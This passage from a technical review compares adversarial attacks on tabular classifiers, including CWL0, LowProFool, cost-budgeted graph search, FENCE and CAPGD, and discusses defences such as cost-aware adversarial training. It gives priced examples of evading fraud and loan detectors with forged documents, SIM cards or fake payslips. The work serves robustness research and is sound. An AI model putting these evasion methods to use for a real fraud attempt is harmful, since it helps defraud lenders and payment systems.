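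The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, since the product is already in units of loss. An attacker could also measure each contribution by restoring one feature at a time and checking the loss. This would take at most 13 model evaluations on Adult, fewer than a full TabPGD run can use, and would avoid judging a complete change of category by the gradient at a single point.

### Results with and without freezing

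The table gives the average number of changed features, the share of rows that fooled the multilayer perceptron, and the share that fooled it and satisfied the mined rules. In each pair, the first figure is for TabPGD alone and the second is for TabPGD with CWL0. All figures were measured before the solver repaired any rows.

| Dataset | Features changed | Fooled the model | Fooled it and feasible |
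|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (10 features) | 5.54 → 2.07 | 99.8% → 94.0% | 19.3% → 47.4% |
| Bank (11 features) | 6.17 → 2.90 | 77.1% → 78.1% | 9.9% → 16.0% |
| Adult (13 features) | 4.44 → 2.32 | 86.6% → 87.5% | 16.3% → 20.4% |

CWL0 cut the average number of changed features by 63% on phishing, 53% on bank and 48% on Adult. The small gains in success rate on bank and Adult are within the variation between runs, so freezing features did not measurably reduce the success rate on those two datasets.

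On phishing, the success rate fell by almost six percentage points, far more than the variation between runs. This is odd because the first run of CWL0 is ordinary TabPGD, so an implementation that kept the last row that fooled the model would lose no successes. Perhaps CWL0 sometimes returns the row from its final run even when that run failed.

The feasible success rate rose on every dataset and more than doubled on phishing. Neither version used the mined rules, so the improvement comes from changing fewer features. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that this disturbs fewer of the relations between features, which makes sense because the original row usually satisfied the rules. With the more permissive rules from their second set of experiments, the feasible success rate rose from 54.7% to 77.7% on phishing, but by only about one percentage point on bank and Adult.

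CWL0 also seems to leave the attack relying almost entirely on category switches, at least on phishing. The largest change to any ordered feature there averaged 0.0005 of the range, down from 0.007 without freezing. That is less than two of TabPGD's hundred small steps, too little to have much effect on most predictions. A score in natural units would produce this pattern by freezing the numeric features first, but a fair score would too, because the budget restricts only those features.

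Results were similar for TabNet on Adult, where feasible successful attacks changed an average of 1.35 features and the largest change to an ordered feature averaged 0.001. The average number of features changed was 2.52 on bank and 3.28 on phishing. There are no matching TabNet figures without CWL0, so the effect of CWL0 on these results is unknown.

The low counts also depend on how many features the model uses. The phishing model uses only 10 of 48, and Zhang and colleagues warn that reducing the feature set can let an attacker evade a classifier with fewer changes. An attacker might have to change more than two features to evade a detector that used all 48.

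Running TabPGD on every small set of features would be a practical way to check how close CWL0 comes to the true minimum. The phishing data has 10 features, which form 45 pairs, so trying every set of one or two features would take 55 runs per row. Adult would need 91. TabPGD can miss adversarial examples, so these runs wouldn't prove that a row needs at least three changes, but they would reveal cases where CWL0 changes more features than necessary.

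### What the averages leave out

The counts cover only rows that both fooled the model and satisfied the mined rules. On phishing, these are 19.3% of rows without CWL0 and 47.4% with it, so the two averages describe different sets of rows. Counts for rows that fooled the model but broke the rules are missing.

The missing rows could change the averages considerably. Without CWL0, the average over all phishing successes would be 1.9 if every infeasible success had one changed feature, and 9.1 if every one had ten. With CWL0, the corresponding limits are 1.5 and 6.0. These ranges overlap, so the published averages don't prove that CWL0 reduced the number of changed features across all successes. I still expect that it did, because CWL0 starts with TabPGD's result and removes features from the set that TabPGD changed. Rows that break rules probably have more changes than rows that don't, so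 the average over all successes for TabPGD alone is likely to be above 5.54.

A second problem is that CaFA's success rate includes rows that the model misclassified before the attack. CWL0 could freeze every feature in such a row and still record a success with no changes. The Adult model misclassifies 13.9% of rows without any attack, and only 20.4% of rows are feasible successes with CWL0. If 10% of all rows were successes with no changes, the remaining successes, about another 10% of rows, would need an average of about 4.6 changes to produce the published average of 2.32.

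The same problem affects comparisons with other attacks. MoEvA2 is a genetic search that uses only the model's output probabilities. On the bank dataset, its feasible successes changed an average of 1.29 features, compared with 2.90 for CWL0. But MoEvA2 fooled the model on only 20.7% of rows, and the model was already wrong on 11.0%. Its average may be low because it succeeded mainly on the easiest rows. A fairer test would leave out rows the model already misclassified and compare the attacks on the rows where both succeed.

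MoEvA2's phishing results show the trade-off between how many features change and by how much. Its feasible successes changed 1.87 features on average, slightly fewer than with CWL0, but the largest change to an ordered feature averaged 17% of the range, five times TabPGD's limit.

### Adding features one at a time

Saliency attacks start with no changes and add them, whereas CWL0 starts with many and removes some. The best known saliency attack is the Jacobian-based one that Papernot and colleagues designed for images. The Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each input coordinate affects the model's output for each class. The attack picks the coordinates that most increase the output for the wrong class while reducing the outputs for the other classes, changes them by a fixed amount, and repeats until the model misclassifies the image. With two classes whose probabilities add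 up to 1, the attack ranks coordinates by the size of a single gradient.

For the linear fraud detector, adding features one at a time works perfectly. The attack picks the feature worth 2.5, then the one worth 2.0, and stops. It needs one gradient per added feature, so it takes little compute when a few changes suffice. On a neural network, it can miss two features that only work together, because if changing either one alone does nothing, neither has a useful gradient at the original row. An attack that begins by changing every feature has a better chance of including both.

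Tabular data requires two changes to the method. First, the attack should multiply each gradient by the largest change the budget allows, because a gradient per dollar and a gradient per year are not comparable. Second, it should treat a category switch as one move and score it by the difference between the gradients for the new and old categories. The original attack can change pixels in pairs, but it moves both in the same direction, whereas a category switch has to lower one coordinate and raise another.

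Sheatsley and colleagues adapted the saliency approach to tabular data and called it CSP. They reported that 80% of CSP's altered phishing rows satisfied the permissive rules before any repair, compared with 25% for their PGD variant. This agrees with the CWL0 results, where changing fewer features also made rule violations less common.

### What sparse image attacks would need

Newer image attacks limit the number of changed pixels inside the gradient loop, so they don't need a complete run for every feature they remove. All three attacks in the table would have to be modified to handle one-hot groups.

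| Attack | How it limits the count | What it would need for one-hot groups |
|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | After each step, keeps roughly the k largest pixel changes and resets the rest | A ranking of whole columns by their effect on the loss, and a valid category in each |
| σ-zero | Minimises a smooth substitute for the count and resets small changes to zero | A substitute that counts each column once, and a way to choose definite categories |
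| Sparse-PGD | Learns which k pixels to change separately from how to change them | One on–off entry per column, and a category choice in place of a colour |

PGD0 already treats the three colour values of a pixel as a group, much like a one-hot block, but it can mix those values freely, and a mixture of job categories isn't a valid job. Ranking changes by size would also distort the choice of features, because a category switch has a length of 1.41, while TabPGD lets a scaled number move by at most 0.033. PGD0 would therefore keep almost any category switch over any numerical change.

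The smooth count in σ-zero has the opposite bias. It replaces each coordinate's contribution with δ²/(δ² + σ), where σ is a small constant. If σ is 0.001, a category switch counts as almost 2, because two coordinates move by 1 each, while a numerical feature that moves by 0.033 counts as about 0.5. One switch would therefore count about as much as four numerical changes of that size. Adding up the squared changes within each block before applying the formula reduces the switch's count to almost 1, and a smaller σ brings the numerical feature's count closer to 1.

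*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a smooth count to groups of colour channels and neighbouring pixels, and reports a 100% success rate on two standard image collections. One-hot blocks would be simpler groups because they never overlap. Treating each block as one group would correct the count, but the attack would still need something like Gumbel-softmax or TabPGD's running total to produce valid categories.

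Sparse-PGD seems to me the easiest to adapt, because it separates the choice of features from the choice of values. TabPGD could supply the values, while Sparse-PGD's on-off entries selected at most k columns. This would also cap the number of changes, which CWL0 does not do. *USAD* (2026), which tests a detector of adversarial images, uses Sparse-PGD with fixed budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels.

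Recent image attacks also check whether a change helps before accepting it, which neither TabPGD nor CWL0 does. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes GRS, an attack that uses gradients to propose changes and the loss to decide which to keep. The paper shows six images that GRS fooled by changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each, while Sparse-PGD and a random search failed on all six. Six chosen examples don't establish a success rate, but the check would be easy to add to an attack on tables.

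*RLGPA* starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and restores groups of pixels, using reinforcement learning to choose the group sizes. Choosing good groups matters when thousands of pixels have changed, but a row with six changed columns has only 63 possible groups to restore, so an attacker could try them all.

### A sparse method tested on tables

In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) tested a sparse method on seven tabular datasets, all with only numerical features. Their main aim is to explain decisions, for example by finding the smallest rise in income that would get a refused loan approved. The same search can start from a correctly classified row and look for a change that makes the model misclassify it.

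The method replaces the count of changed features with a penalty on pairs of them. Each feature gets a value that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as its change grows, reaching 0.46 for a change of 0.1 and 0.99 for a change of 0.5. The penalty multiplies the two values in each pair, applies a weight, and sums the results. In one version, the weight is 1 for uncorrelated features and 0 for the most strongly correlated pair in the table.

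As printed, this part of the objective penalises pairs of changed features, so it isn't really a count of changes. A single changed feature adds nothing, although a separate term still penalises the size of the change. Two fully changed, uncorrelated features add about 1, three add about 3 and four add about 6. The most strongly correlated pair can change together without adding anything. This helps to keep a row plausible, since income and credit limit usually rise together, but an attacker may still have to forge two documents.

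One-hot columns would distort the penalty further. Switching the category in two columns changes four coordinates, two in each column, which form four pairs across the columns. With weights of 1, these pairs would add about 4 to the penalty, compared with about 1 for two numerical changes, even before counting the pairs within each column. To treat both kinds of feature alike, the method would have to calculate one value per column and form the pairs from those.

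## Effort as importance or money: LowProFool and cost budgets

Counting changed features gives a new email address and a forged diploma the same weight. TabPGD's standardised ℓ∞ distance also ignores the difference in effort, because it measures each change relative to the feature's range. LowProFool, an attack from 2019, weights each change by how closely an expert would examine that feature. Later work assigns every change a cost in dollars and gives the attacker a budget.

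### LowProFool's objective

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a bank customer who lies on a loan application. A loan officer will check the applicant's income carefully but probably not how many pets they have. The customer should therefore make small changes to the features the officer cares about and larger changes to the others, even if the total change is bigger.

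Each feature gets an importance weight, and LowProFool looks for the change r that minimises

g(r) = L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖₂

where t is the class that the attacker wants, L is the cross-entropy loss for that class, and v ⊙ r multiplies each feature's change by its weight. A larger λ makes the attack more reluctant to touch important features. Ballet and colleagues set the weights from the absolute correlation between each feature and the outcome, as a simple substitute for an expert's judgement.

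The attack starts with no change and runs gradient descent on g for a fixed number of steps. After each step, it clips every feature to the range of values in its column. It returns the row with the smallest weighted change among all those along the way that fooled the model. It has no budget ε, so only λ and the column ranges keep the row close to the original. LowProFool's objective, a distance plus a penalty, looks more like C&W's than DeepFool's, although He and colleagues call the attack an updated version of DeepFool.

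Suppose a linear model approves a loan only if the applicant's risk score falls by 0.5. The score falls by 2 per unit of scaled income and by 0.5 per unit of scaled pet ownership. The importance weights are 0.8 for income and 0.1 for pet ownership. The table compares the shortest change that lowers the score enough with the one that has the smallest weighted length.

| | Change in income | Change in pets | Length | Weighted length |
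|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest change | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Smallest weighted change | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The weighting cuts the change in income by almost four-fifths, but the applicant now has to claim a very large number of pets.

LowProFool applies only to continuous features. Ballet and colleagues treated whole numbers as continuous and dropped unordered categories from their data. They say that an altered row's values should be rounded where necessary, but the algorithm only clips them.

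### How LowProFool performed

Ballet and colleagues attacked neural networks on four credit datasets, using 250 test rows from each. Each pair of numbers below lists LowProFool first and DeepFool second.

| Dataset | Success rate | Average length | Average weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94.0%, 100% | 0.344, 0.210 | 0.039, 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 85.6%, 99.6% | 0.061, 0.023 | 0.002, 0.005 |
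| Australian credit | 96.8%, 100% | 0.710, 0.500 | 0.210, 0.263 |
| Lending Club loans | 94.4%, 99.6% | 0.124, 0.107 | 0.014, 0.024 |

LowProFool made longer changes than DeepFool on every dataset, but their weighted length was 20–60% lower. LowProFool minimises weighted length and DeepFool does not, so this reduction mainly confirms that the optimisation works. The averages also leave out the 3–14% of rows on which LowProFool failed, and those rows probably needed the largest changes.

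FGSM fooled the models on at most 59% of rows, and on none in two datasets. Ballet and colleagues conclude that it doesn't suit tabular data. A later study by He and colleagues found that FGSM did almost as well as PGD on tabular data, so the failure more likely came from the settings or the implementation.

On the Australian data, the average weighted change was almost four times the weighted distance between an applicant and their nearest neighbour, so a change of that size is hardly imperceptible by LowProFool's own measure. On the other three datasets, the change was less than half the distance to the nearest neighbour.

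He and colleagues (2024) tested LowProFool on measures that don't use importance weights. Of the three attacks without a fixed budget, they ranked LowProFool as more noticeable than DeepFool and C&W. They also found that it disturbed columns with closely spaced values about as much as FGSM and PGD did. This doesn't refute the original results, because LowProFool is designed to allow larger changes in unimportant columns. But no loan officer was asked to look for the altered rows in either study, so the claim that experts would miss them remains untested.

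Correlation is also a crude guide to what an expert would check. If the youngest and oldest borrowers both default more often than the rest, age may have almost no correlation with default, and LowProFool would put little penalty on changing it. A feature can also be important to an expert but easy to falsify. An email domain may be a strong sign of fraud, but a fraudster can register a new address in minutes.

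### The case against imperceptibility

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, reject LowProFool's goal of making changes imperceptible. They imagine a fraud detector that sees the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It isn't clear whether a change from 200 to 201 dollars is imperceptible, or what the word would mean for a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone. Imperceptibility also matters little here, because a fraudster who gets 2,000 dollars past the detector instead of 200 makes a larger profit even though the change is easy to perceive.

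Attacks defined by a cost budget also drop the usual requirement that the row's correct label stay the same. If a fraudster can afford the change and the detector then lets the payment through, the attack is a threat whatever the altered row's correct label is. This avoids having to prove that a changed row keeps its old label, but it fits fraud better than lending, because a loan applicant who really finds a better job has changed the row without deceiving anyone.

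Their framework still accounts for detection, but as an expense. A fraudster who expects to be caught one time in ten can subtract the expected loss from the gain.

### Prices, budgets and profit

Kireev and colleagues give every change to a feature a price and add the prices up:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Unlike a distance, the cost of changing a feature can depend on the direction of the change, and it is infinite if the change is impossible. LowProFool is a special case in which the cost depends on the feature's importance.

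The cost of changing a numerical feature doesn't have to be proportional to the size of the change. One way to improve a credit score is "piggybacking", in which someone with an excellent record shares a line of credit for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs 10,000 dollars and moves the score halfway to the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95, and going from 0.5 to 0.875 takes two deals.

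A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every row. A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if the gain g, such as the value of the payment, exceeds the price of the attack by at least some margin τ. If the attack can't change the gain, each row has its own budget of g − τ. With a margin of 50 dollars, the attacker would spend up to 150 dollars on a 200-dollar payment and up to 1,950 on a 2,000-dollar one, but would ignore a 40-dollar payment.

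### A priced loan application

The Home Credit data, which M-Attack also used, provides an example. Kireev and colleagues estimate that an applicant can get a SIM card for 10 dollars, have a car's ownership papers temporarily transferred to them for 100 dollars, and raise their reported income at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. Suppose a model gives an applicant an approval score of 0.30 and approves loans above 0.50. The score changes used below are made up and, for simplicity, add together.

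| Change | Price | Rise in score | Rise per 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work phone → work phone | $10 | 0.05 | 0.500 |
| No car → car | $100 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Income up by $500 | $500 | 0.08 | 0.016 |

All three changes together bring the score to 0.53 and cost 610 dollars. No two of them are enough, so the attack fails with a budget of 100 dollars and succeeds with 1,000. If the applicant borrows 2,000 dollars with no intention of repaying it, the profit is 1,390 dollars.

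The norms would measure the same attack very differently. ℓ0 counts three equal changes, and ℓ2 gives the phone and the car the same weight, although one costs ten times as much as the other. If incomes in the data span 500,000 dollars, the income change, which is the most expensive, covers only 0.001 of the range and would add almost nothing to the ℓ2 norm.

### Finding cheap attacks by graph search

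Kireev and colleagues use a graph to search for attacks. Each point is a possible row, and each line joins two rows that differ in one feature and is labelled with the cost of that change. Continuous features can take only values on a grid. A coarse grid makes the search faster but may miss a cheaper attack that uses values between those on the grid.

Their algorithm, Universal Greedy, takes every affordable change to one feature and divides the rise in the model's score for the target class by the change's price. It makes the change with the highest ratio, then repeats from the new row. In the loan example, it changes the phone first, then the car, then the income. Every row it tries has valid categories. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, so it also works on tree ensembles.

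Greedy buying can waste money. If the applicant's score had started at 0.42, the 100-dollar car alone would have been enough, but the algorithm would still have bought the phone first, for a total of 110 dollars. Kireev and colleagues measured this waste on the IEEE-CIS payments data against an exhaustive search for the cheapest attack. Against TabNet, Universal Greedy's attacks cost only 3% more than the minimum on average. Across three types of model, the median attack cost the minimum, but the average was 80% above it, and a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum. On IEEE-CIS a new payment card costs 20 dollars and a false device type 10 cents, so one unnecessary card is enough to produce such a ratio.

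Against TabNet, Universal Greedy succeeded more often and found cheaper attacks than a version of PGD that used the same prices, even when PGD had 1,000 steps. But this PGD baseline searched through fractional categories and converted them to valid ones only at the end, a weakness that TabPGD avoids. The attacker could also change only three features, which makes direct search easy. The comparison supports graph search for small problems, but gives little reason to expect the same result with dozens of changeable features.

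### Success at several budgets

The first results table covers IEEE-CIS and TwitterBot, a set of about 3,400 Twitter accounts that the model must classify as people or bots. The figures are averages over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet. At break-even, the attacker spends up to the full gain from each row.

| Budget | IEEE-CIS | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed budget | 45.3% ($10) | 80.2% ($1,000) |
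| Higher fixed budget | 56.6% ($30) | 85.4% ($10,000) |
| Break-even | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| Unlimited | 68.2% | 87.0% |

On IEEE-CIS the attacker can change the device type for 10 cents, the email domain for 20 cents and the card type for 20 dollars. A budget of 10 dollars therefore covers the first two changes, and 30 dollars covers all three. The rise from 45.3% to 56.6% between these budgets comes from being able to change the card type.

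The same prices make the last figure in that column, 68.2% for Universal Greedy, doubtful. All three changes together cost 20.30 dollars, so an unlimited budget allows no changes that a 30-dollar budget does not, and the two success rates should be identical. They are, at about 56%, for two versions of the search that keep 10 or 100 candidate rows at a time. The 68.2% probably comes from a different set of runs or an error in the table.

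The TwitterBot results show why profit matters. The attacks could disguise four in five accounts for 1,000 dollars or less, but only about one in five was profitable to disguise. The second figure depends on an arbitrary exchange rate, since Kireev and colleagues valued each account at one dollar per follower.

Attacks on the Home Credit models have plotted success rates of roughly 80% or higher, even with a budget of one dollar. With one dollar, an applicant can change only a few things, such as the weekday and hour of the application, the type of contract, or whether the form includes an email address. The models were only 65–68% accurate, so many applicants were probably close to the decision boundary before the attack. The reported profits of 400,000 to 600,000 per attack count the whole loan as gain, which makes sense only if the borrower repays nothing.

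Success rates differed widely between models. With a high enough budget, the attack fooled TabNet on nearly every IEEE-CIS row it targeted, at an average profit of 125 dollars to the attacker. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate before the attack.

### Making prices work with gradients

Adversarial training requires a huge number of examples, and graph search is too slow to generate them because it takes thousands of model evaluations per row. Kireev and colleagues therefore built a faster approximation that uses PGD to generate examples during training, and kept the graph search for testing.

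The approximation lets categories take fractional values. The cost of changing a categorical feature is the price of the cheapest available change multiplied by half the ℓ1 distance between the one-hot blocks. A complete switch costs the full price, while moving from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.3) costs 30% of it, or 3 dollars for the SIM card. Numerical features have one price per unit for increases and another for decreases.

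This relaxed price never exceeds the real one, so training still allows every attack a fraudster could afford. It also allows some attacks that no fraudster could carry out, because of the fractions and because every category in a column now costs as little as the cheapest.

The total is a weighted ℓ1 norm, and after each PGD step a projection brings the row back within the budget. It works like M-Attack's projection, except that each change shrinks by an amount proportional to its price per unit. This price depends on the feature's units. The table applies the projection to the loan example with a budget of 100 dollars, first with income in dollars and then with income divided by a range of 500,000 dollars.

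| Change before projection | Left with income in dollars | Left with income scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Work phone ($10) | none | 99% of the switch |
| Car ($100) | none | 90% of the switch |
| Income up by $500 ($500) | up by $100 | none |

Both results cost exactly 100 dollars, but they are different attacks. Prices determine which attacks are affordable, but the scale of the columns still influences which of them PGD finds. Kireev and colleagues mention scaling only as a way to reduce numerical errors. PGD takes 20 steps and may recover from a poor projection, so it's hard to say how much the column scale affects the trained model.

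### What cost-aware training gains

A defended model should at least beat a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. On TwitterBot, dropping those features lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more sophisticated defense was unnecessary. The same approach gave an accuracy of 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and 55.6% on Home Credit, which is not far above guessing.

Kireev and colleagues report the accuracy of each defended model in the conference version of their paper, from the 2023 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. On IEEE-CIS, the undefended TabNet was 77% accurate. Training against a budget of 1 dollar reduced this to 73%, 10 dollars to 69% and 30 dollars to 66%. The last model is less accurate than one that ignores the changeable features, and no attacker in this setting can fool that model. Training was more worthwhile on Home Credit, where a model trained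 against a budget of 1,000 dollars was still 67% accurate, one point below the undefended model.

Models generally resisted attackers who spent no more than the training budget, but not those who spent more. Training against a fixed budget was also a poor defence against attackers who sought profit. On Home Credit, it barely reduced their profits, and they made more from a model trained against a budget of 4,000 dollars than from the undefended model. Training with a separate budget for each row, based on its value, reduced the success of both kinds of attacker. This approach prioritises protecting the largest loans and lets attacks on some small ones succeed.

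A follow-up, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), removes one of the approximation's main flaws by giving each pair of categories its own price. A fraudster can buy a Yahoo address for 12 cents, but an Earthlink address requires an internet subscription costing about 50 dollars, and some domains no longer accept new users. A model can therefore keep relying on the expensive domains while learning to rely less on the cheap ones.

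Their attack, Cat-PGD, also forces the coordinates of each one-hot block to sum to 1, which the printed projections of M-Attack and PCAA do not. After each gradient step, it alternates for 20 rounds between a projection that restores valid probabilities and one that restores the budget. It sorts each numerical feature into ten bins and treats the bins as categories. In their tests, models trained with Cat-PGD were more accurate than models trained with the earlier approximation, both with and without an attack.

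The table shows TabNet before and after training with Cat-PGD. The attack is the graph search. The three datasets cover online payments, bank credit applications and simulated card purchases.

| Dataset and attack budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 79.0% → 74.9% | 40.1% → 72.6% |
| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | 75.5% → 70.9% | 48.3% → 70.4% |
| Credit card transactions, $100 | 83.1% → 72.8% | 70.6% → 72.6% |

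On IEEE-CIS and Bank Account Fraud, training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack. On card transactions, it lowers ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by two. By interpolation between the two columns, the trained model becomes more accurate overall once about 11% of fraudsters attack on IEEE-CIS, 17% on Bank Account Fraud and 84% on card transactions. These thresholds apply to test data in which half the rows are fraudulent. Real fraud is much rarer, which would probably raise all three.

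The protection can also carry over to tree ensembles. Kireev and colleagues use Cat-PGD to train an embedding for each category, merge categories with very similar embeddings, and train the trees on the result as usual. On IEEE-CIS, this raised a random forest's robust accuracy from 48.0% to 81.0% but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 83.6% to 81.0%. The attack no longer reduced the forest's accuracy, presumably because the categories that a fraudster could afford to swap had become almost indistinguishable to the trees.

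### Who sets the prices?

Cost budgets require someone to set prices by hand for every new table. Kireev and colleagues looked up the prices of stolen cards and email accounts on illicit marketplaces, but they describe several of their other figures as estimates for the sake of an example. They acknowledge that their defences rely on knowing the attacker's prices, budget and how much the attacker values each success. The 2023 follow-up leaves the study of how wrong prices affect the results to future work.

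The price assigned to a change could have a large effect. In the Home Credit data, raising income by a dollar costs the attacker a dollar. For the Bank Account Fraud data, the follow-up assumes that an attacker can change an applicant's income with a fake payslip for about 10 dollars. At the second price, altering the loan application in the example costs 120 dollars instead of 610. Both prices are plausible, and choosing between them matters more than most differences between the algorithms.

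Kireev and colleagues reply that norms need the same kind of judgement. Setting ε means deciding how large a change an attacker could make, which also requires knowledge of the field. The choice of norm then implicitly determines how changes to different features compare. ℓ0 counts a new SIM card and a new university diploma as one change each, while Home Credit's list prices them at 10 and 1,000 dollars. Under ℓ∞, an attacker who has changed one column can change a second by the same amount without using any more of the budget. LowProFool weights changes according to a correlation. None of these is more neutral than a price list, and a price list is easier for a fraud investigator to correct.

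The reply is convincing up to a point, but the prices could still be wrong. One advantage of a norm is that nobody can adjust it for each dataset until the defence looks good. Publishing results for several price lists would address that worry, and the graph search makes this easy because only the prices have to change.

Defenders also don't need exact prices. A model that withstands every attack an attacker can afford at prices below the real ones also withstands every attack they can afford at the real prices. Research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their features to get a better decision, takes a similar approach. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) and *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) both propose training for the worst case over a set of possible cost functions. If the attacker's budget is fixed and each price lies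 within a known range, the worst case is the lowest price in each range. But assuming prices that are too low can reduce accuracy. Halving every price has the same effect as doubling the attacker's budget, and on IEEE-CIS a generous budget left the model less accurate than one that ignored the changeable features.

Adding up separate prices can also overstate the total cost, because one false payslip may change an applicant's income, employer and occupation together, and one stolen card can serve for several payments. Home Credit has six features that record whether the applicant's registered address, home and workplace are in different regions or cities. Kireev and colleagues charge 100 dollars to change each one, although a single new address could change several of them.

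They say they avoided features that depend on each other, but these six clearly do. An applicant who is registered in the region where they live, and who lives in the region where they work, must also be registered in the region where they work. A search that treats the features as independent can change only the last of these for 100 dollars and produce an application that no real person could submit.

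## Rules that link columns: C-PGD, CAPGD and CAA

The search that produced the impossible Home Credit application treated six linked features as independent. An attack can avoid impossible rows if an analyst first writes rules for how the features depend on each other. FENCE, an attack from 2019, uses these rules to recompute the dependent features after every change. C-PGD and its successor CAPGD instead lower the score of any row that breaks a rule.

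### Changing a feature and its dependents together

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) group features that depend on each other into families. One of their models detects malicious web domains. Its features include the number of computers that contacted a domain, the total number of connections and the average number per computer. If a single computer made all 15 connections to a domain, the average must also be 15.

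On each pass, FENCE picks the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature has no dependents, FENCE takes an ordinary gradient step and projects the row back into an ℓ2 budget. Otherwise, it changes one representative feature of its family, such as the total number of connections, and recomputes the others from it. If the new row exceeds the budget, FENCE halves the change and tries again.

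C&W ignores these links between columns. In one row with a single computer, the total number of connections and the average per computer should have been equal, but C&W raised the total from 15 to 233.56 and the average only to 59.94. FENCE would keep the two equal, although none of its listed rules would prevent a fractional number of connections.

Chernikova and Oprea also tested whether repairing rows after the attack would be enough. They used 412 malicious domains that the model had detected. At an ℓ2 distance of 20, FENCE evaded detection on 98.3% of them and plain C&W on about 98%, but the C&W rows broke the rules. Once they recomputed the dependent features in those rows, only 2 of the 412 still evaded the detector. (That is about 0.5%, although the paper prints 0.005%.)

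This is good evidence for applying the rules during the search, at least for attacks like C&W that change nearly every feature. Repairing violations after the search would probably do less damage to an attack like FENCE, which changed about four features on average.

FENCE's second test used CTU-13, a collection of normal and botnet traffic from a Czech university. The attacker could only add traffic, so the malware would keep working. FENCE evaded the detector on 99% of rows at a distance of 16. At distances above 10, it added at most 12 connections. The number of added connections describes the attacker's effort much better than the distance does.

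One altered domain row would take more effort, because its registration age rises from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this and suggest freezing the feature if changing it would take too much effort.

FENCE's main drawback is that someone must first choose a representative feature for every family and specify how the others follow from it.

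### Turning a rule into a penalty

Constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD) needs only the rules. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* how it converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when a row satisfies the rule and grows as the row moves further from satisfying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | the absolute value of a − b |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
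| a < b | max(0, a − b + a tiny margin) |
| Rule A and rule B | penalty A + penalty B |
| Rule A or rule B | the smaller of the two penalties |

The attack then follows the gradient of the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties:

L′(x) = L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

where ω runs over the rules. In credit data, for example, an applicant's open accounts cannot exceed their total accounts. Suppose the loss rises by 0.3 for each extra open account and does not depend on the total.

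| Open accounts | Total accounts | Penalty | Slope for open accounts | Slope for total accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 | +1 |

With 9 open accounts, the penalty has no effect and the attack adds more open accounts. With 12, the penalty makes the attack remove open accounts and raise the total until the row satisfies the rule again.

A penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. If the loss rose by 1.5 per open account, the slope at 12 open accounts would be +0.5. With the total fixed, the attack would keep adding open accounts and break the rule by more each time. The printed formula gives every penalty the same weight, so a rule's influence also depends on its units. A rule about income has a thousand times more influence when income is measured in dollars than when it is measured in thousands of dollars.

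Rules that contain "or" cause a different problem. A loan in this data must run for 36 or 60 months. The penalty is zero at both values but rises to 12 at 48 months, so after a small step away from 36, it tends to push the attack back rather than help it reach 60. Rounding similarly undid small steps between categories.

### CAPGD's four changes

Simonetto and colleagues found that C-PGD rarely succeeded, so they designed CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) to improve on it. They changed the step size, added momentum and a second starting point, and strengthened the repair of broken rules.

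C-PGD follows a fixed schedule that, with the ten steps used in the experiments, divides the step size by ten after every step. For a budget of 0.5, the first step size is 0.05, the second is 0.005, and all ten add up to about 0.056. If these numbers are the lengths of the steps, C-PGD can use only about 11% of its budget.

The formula in the 2024 paper multiplies the step size by the raw gradient, so the actual step lengths could differ. A precursor, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), uses the gradient's sign instead. On a table with 63 columns, this would let the ten steps cover a distance of up to 0.44. CAPGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, 20 times C-PGD's first step in either case.

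CAPGD keeps that step size while it is making progress and halves it otherwise. At certain checkpoints, it counts how many steps since the previous checkpoint raised L′. Under the paper's formula, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% did; in the paper's prose, the condition is mistakenly reversed to at least 75%. It also halves the step size if the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint and the best value of L′ has not improved since.

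With ten steps, the checkpoints come after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and at the end. No interval is longer than three steps, and two successes out of three is only 67%, so a single unsuccessful step is always enough to halve the step size.

Momentum keeps the attack from changing direction too abruptly. Each move is three-quarters of the new step plus a quarter of the previous move. If the last move lowered a feature by 0.1 and the new step would raise it by 0.2, the feature rises by 0.125.

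CAPGD's repair handles equalities with a single feature on the left. If records per month must equal records divided by months, CAPGD computes the quotient after each step and writes it into records per month. This resembles how FENCE handles a family of features, but CAPGD doesn't need a separate procedure for each family. The repair can push a row outside the budget. The next step brings it back, and a final check rejects any row still outside it.

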